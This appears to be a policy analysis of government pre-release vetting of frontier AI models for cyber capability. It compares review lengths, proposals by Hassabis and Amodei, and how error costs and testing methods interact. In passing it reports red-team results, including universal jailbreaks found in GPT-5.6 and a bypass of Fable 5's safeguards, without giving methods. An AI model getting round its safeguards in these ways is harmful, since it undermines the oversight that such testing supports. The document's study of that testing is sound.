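These percentages describe the best models available at each date. A model does not improve while officials review it unless its developer keeps training it. If competitors release equally capable models during the review, holding the reviewed model back prevents less harm, and releasing it gives defenders less of an advantage.

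Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 16 per cent increase would raise that to about 18.5 minutes, but the danger would not necessarily rise by the same proportion, because it depends on what an attacker can do in the extra time. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that it does not show when models will reach a particular capability or how they would perform against defended systems.

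Progress also comes in jumps. A 30-day period may bring no important release, or it may bring a model like Mythos Preview. The table is therefore a rough guide to what is lost by waiting on average, but it is unreliable for any particular month.

If a review delays trusted partners' access by 30 days, defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of the time they have to prepare before open-weight models catch up. This estimate assumes that the review doesn't also delay open-weight developers. If those developers learn from closed models after release, the review would delay them too, and defenders would lose less time. Defenders would lose none if the government could do its testing while the developer is still preparing the release. The lag between closed and open-weight models may also change.

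### Who wants which kind of review

David Sacks, quoted in Insurance Journal, prefers 30 days to 90 because, he says, developers can comply without delaying releases. That claim doesn't address whether 30 days is enough for a reliable result.

Judging by recent schedules, he is right only if the government accepts an earlier checkpoint. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days.

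#### Critics of government vetting

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Lyons (2026) opposes mandatory vetting. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs. Since developers can't predict all their models' failures, he expects a government certificate to create "a false sense of security". He also thinks vetting would protect large companies from competition, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups.

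Lyons would rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He points out that Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos Preview and restricted the model without a government mandate. But companies can miss vulnerabilities, as when UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's own large search had not eliminated. This is good evidence for outside testing, though not necessarily for making it compulsory. Lyons's objection to certificates also applies more strongly to a promise that a model is safe than to a finding that it can attack a network.

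The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours light regulation, accepts the order's rejection of licensing but sees a risk in the order. Its *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* quotes Wayne Crews, who worries that the government will gain a larger role in identifying frontier models and choosing trusted partners.

#### Critics who want more

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order created a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a workable mandatory system would need, but ruled out such a system. It also argues that the benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. But the government has not published the benchmark or its error rate. If review became mandatory, developers would have to comply even when the result was a false alarm, so proof that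 the test works would matter more than under a voluntary system.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a sign that the administration has little interest in regulating AI, and adds that most Americans are more sceptical. After Trump cancelled the signing of an order in May, Lawfare had called the abandoned plan about as mild as a serious response could be. It was also concerned that the White House had no dependable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. A longer review would not solve that problem, because after 90 days officials could still disagree about what a result means.

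#### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that developers at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessments were "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

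The rule could cover open and closed models from any country but would exempt models below the frontier. The proposal and the executive order both set a maximum of 30 days, but the proposal, unlike the order, counts the days back from release and does not mention an earlier stage for trusted partners.

Hassabis says that whether testing becomes compulsory should depend on how reliable it is, but he does not say what error rate would be low enough or how the body would measure it. He suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with developers and later adding secret tests that developers did not help write. Quarterly updates might be just fast enough for tests made up of separate tasks, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench less than four months after the benchmark appeared. Building a new range like Zero Energy every quarter would be harder,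 because that one took five months. Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

#### Amodei's two proposals

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold for four kinds of risk, including cyber risk. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they can carry passengers. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment found unacceptable danger, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His list of proposals does not specify how many days the review would take, and he acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need.

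In November, Amodei extended his earlier ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause in AI development. According to a summary by Parekh in *AI* (2026), the principle on testing would also let the government use a defined administrative process to stop a developer from training a model.

The same essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days that people may confuse with a release review. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) explains that a developer would have to wait this long before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This would not by itself stop the developer from selling the model to the public during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and has separately paused general releases of new frontier models.

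In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The effect is limited because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A release delay would have a similarly limited effect on defenders, who would keep their existing tools and miss only the new model's improvements.

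Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want independent testing before a frontier model reaches the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees similar ideas in the executive order and in the assessment methods that government and industry developed after the Fable 5 dispute (*Import AI 465*). The company leaders' agreement matters because the American system depends on their consent. It is weaker evidence that testing works, and the largest developers could also most easily afford compulsory tests.

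### Who pays for each error

Much of the harm from wrongly clearing a model falls on people who had no part in the decision. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, its patients may suffer even if neither they nor the hospital ever used AI.

Liability could make the developer pay some of this cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. But a hospital that sued would probably have to show which model the attackers used and how the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack, and winning would only compensate it for the harm.

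A false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives its customers of a useful product. It also leaves security flaws unfixed for longer, which harms defenders and anyone who depends on their systems. AISI lists benefits of open-weight models that a hosted service can't fully replace. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that the provider can't change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

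If officials restrict a hosted model because of a false alarm, they can lift the restriction later, but defenders will have lost time. By then, attackers may have used a flaw that a defender would have fixed without the restriction.

If a review wrongly clears a hosted model, the mistake is partly reversible. The developer can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, but it can't recover exploits that attackers have already written or data they have stolen. Neither remedy is available once the developer publishes the weights.

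Caution is therefore easier to justify before a developer publishes weights than before it launches a hosted service. Officials can lift a mistaken delay a month later, but they can't undo the publication of weights. In practice, governments may have less time to decide about weights than about a hosted service, as they did with Kimi K3.

### Which methods complement each other

Two methods complement each other when one is likely to catch the other's mistakes. The clearest published example is UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, in which the simulated network revealed a danger that ExploitBench alone would have missed. Their finding that the model's safeguards were weak also helped them interpret its low exploit score.

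UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards and OpenAI's preview of the model also complemented each other, because either alone would have given OpenAI a one-sided view of whether the safeguards were too weak or too strict.

Outside tests can also correct a developer's own evidence. UK AISI's simulations showed that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour were too narrow to support a general conclusion.

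Adding a method helps less if it shares a weakness with the others. AISI used a simple set-up to test open-weight models on both separate tasks and simulated networks. Both results may therefore be too low for the same reason, and their broad agreement does not rule this out. An outside assessor who relies on a developer's test records also shares the developer's blind spots.

Several teams using the same method can also miss the same problem, as the pre-launch testers of Fable 5's safeguards apparently missed the bypass that Amazon researchers reported.

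The value of a second review depends on how independent its mistakes are of the first review's. Suppose each review would miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2² = 0.04). If they miss exactly the same models, the second review adds nothing and 20 per cent will still be missed.

Combining methods can also increase false alarms. If two independent reviews each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless models, and a flag from either stops a release, together they will stop 19 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Requiring both to flag a model would reduce the figure to 1 per cent but let through more dangerous models. UK AISI and CAISI reported their findings on Kimi K3 side by side and did not turn them into a verdict on its release.

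The order in which a government uses the methods also matters. Under the text in the Federal Register, early access and the joint choice of trusted partners apply only to covered frontier models. If the classified benchmark wrongly places a model below the threshold, the framework provides for neither step, and the government loses two chances to catch the mistake. CAISI could still test the model under its own agreement with the developer.
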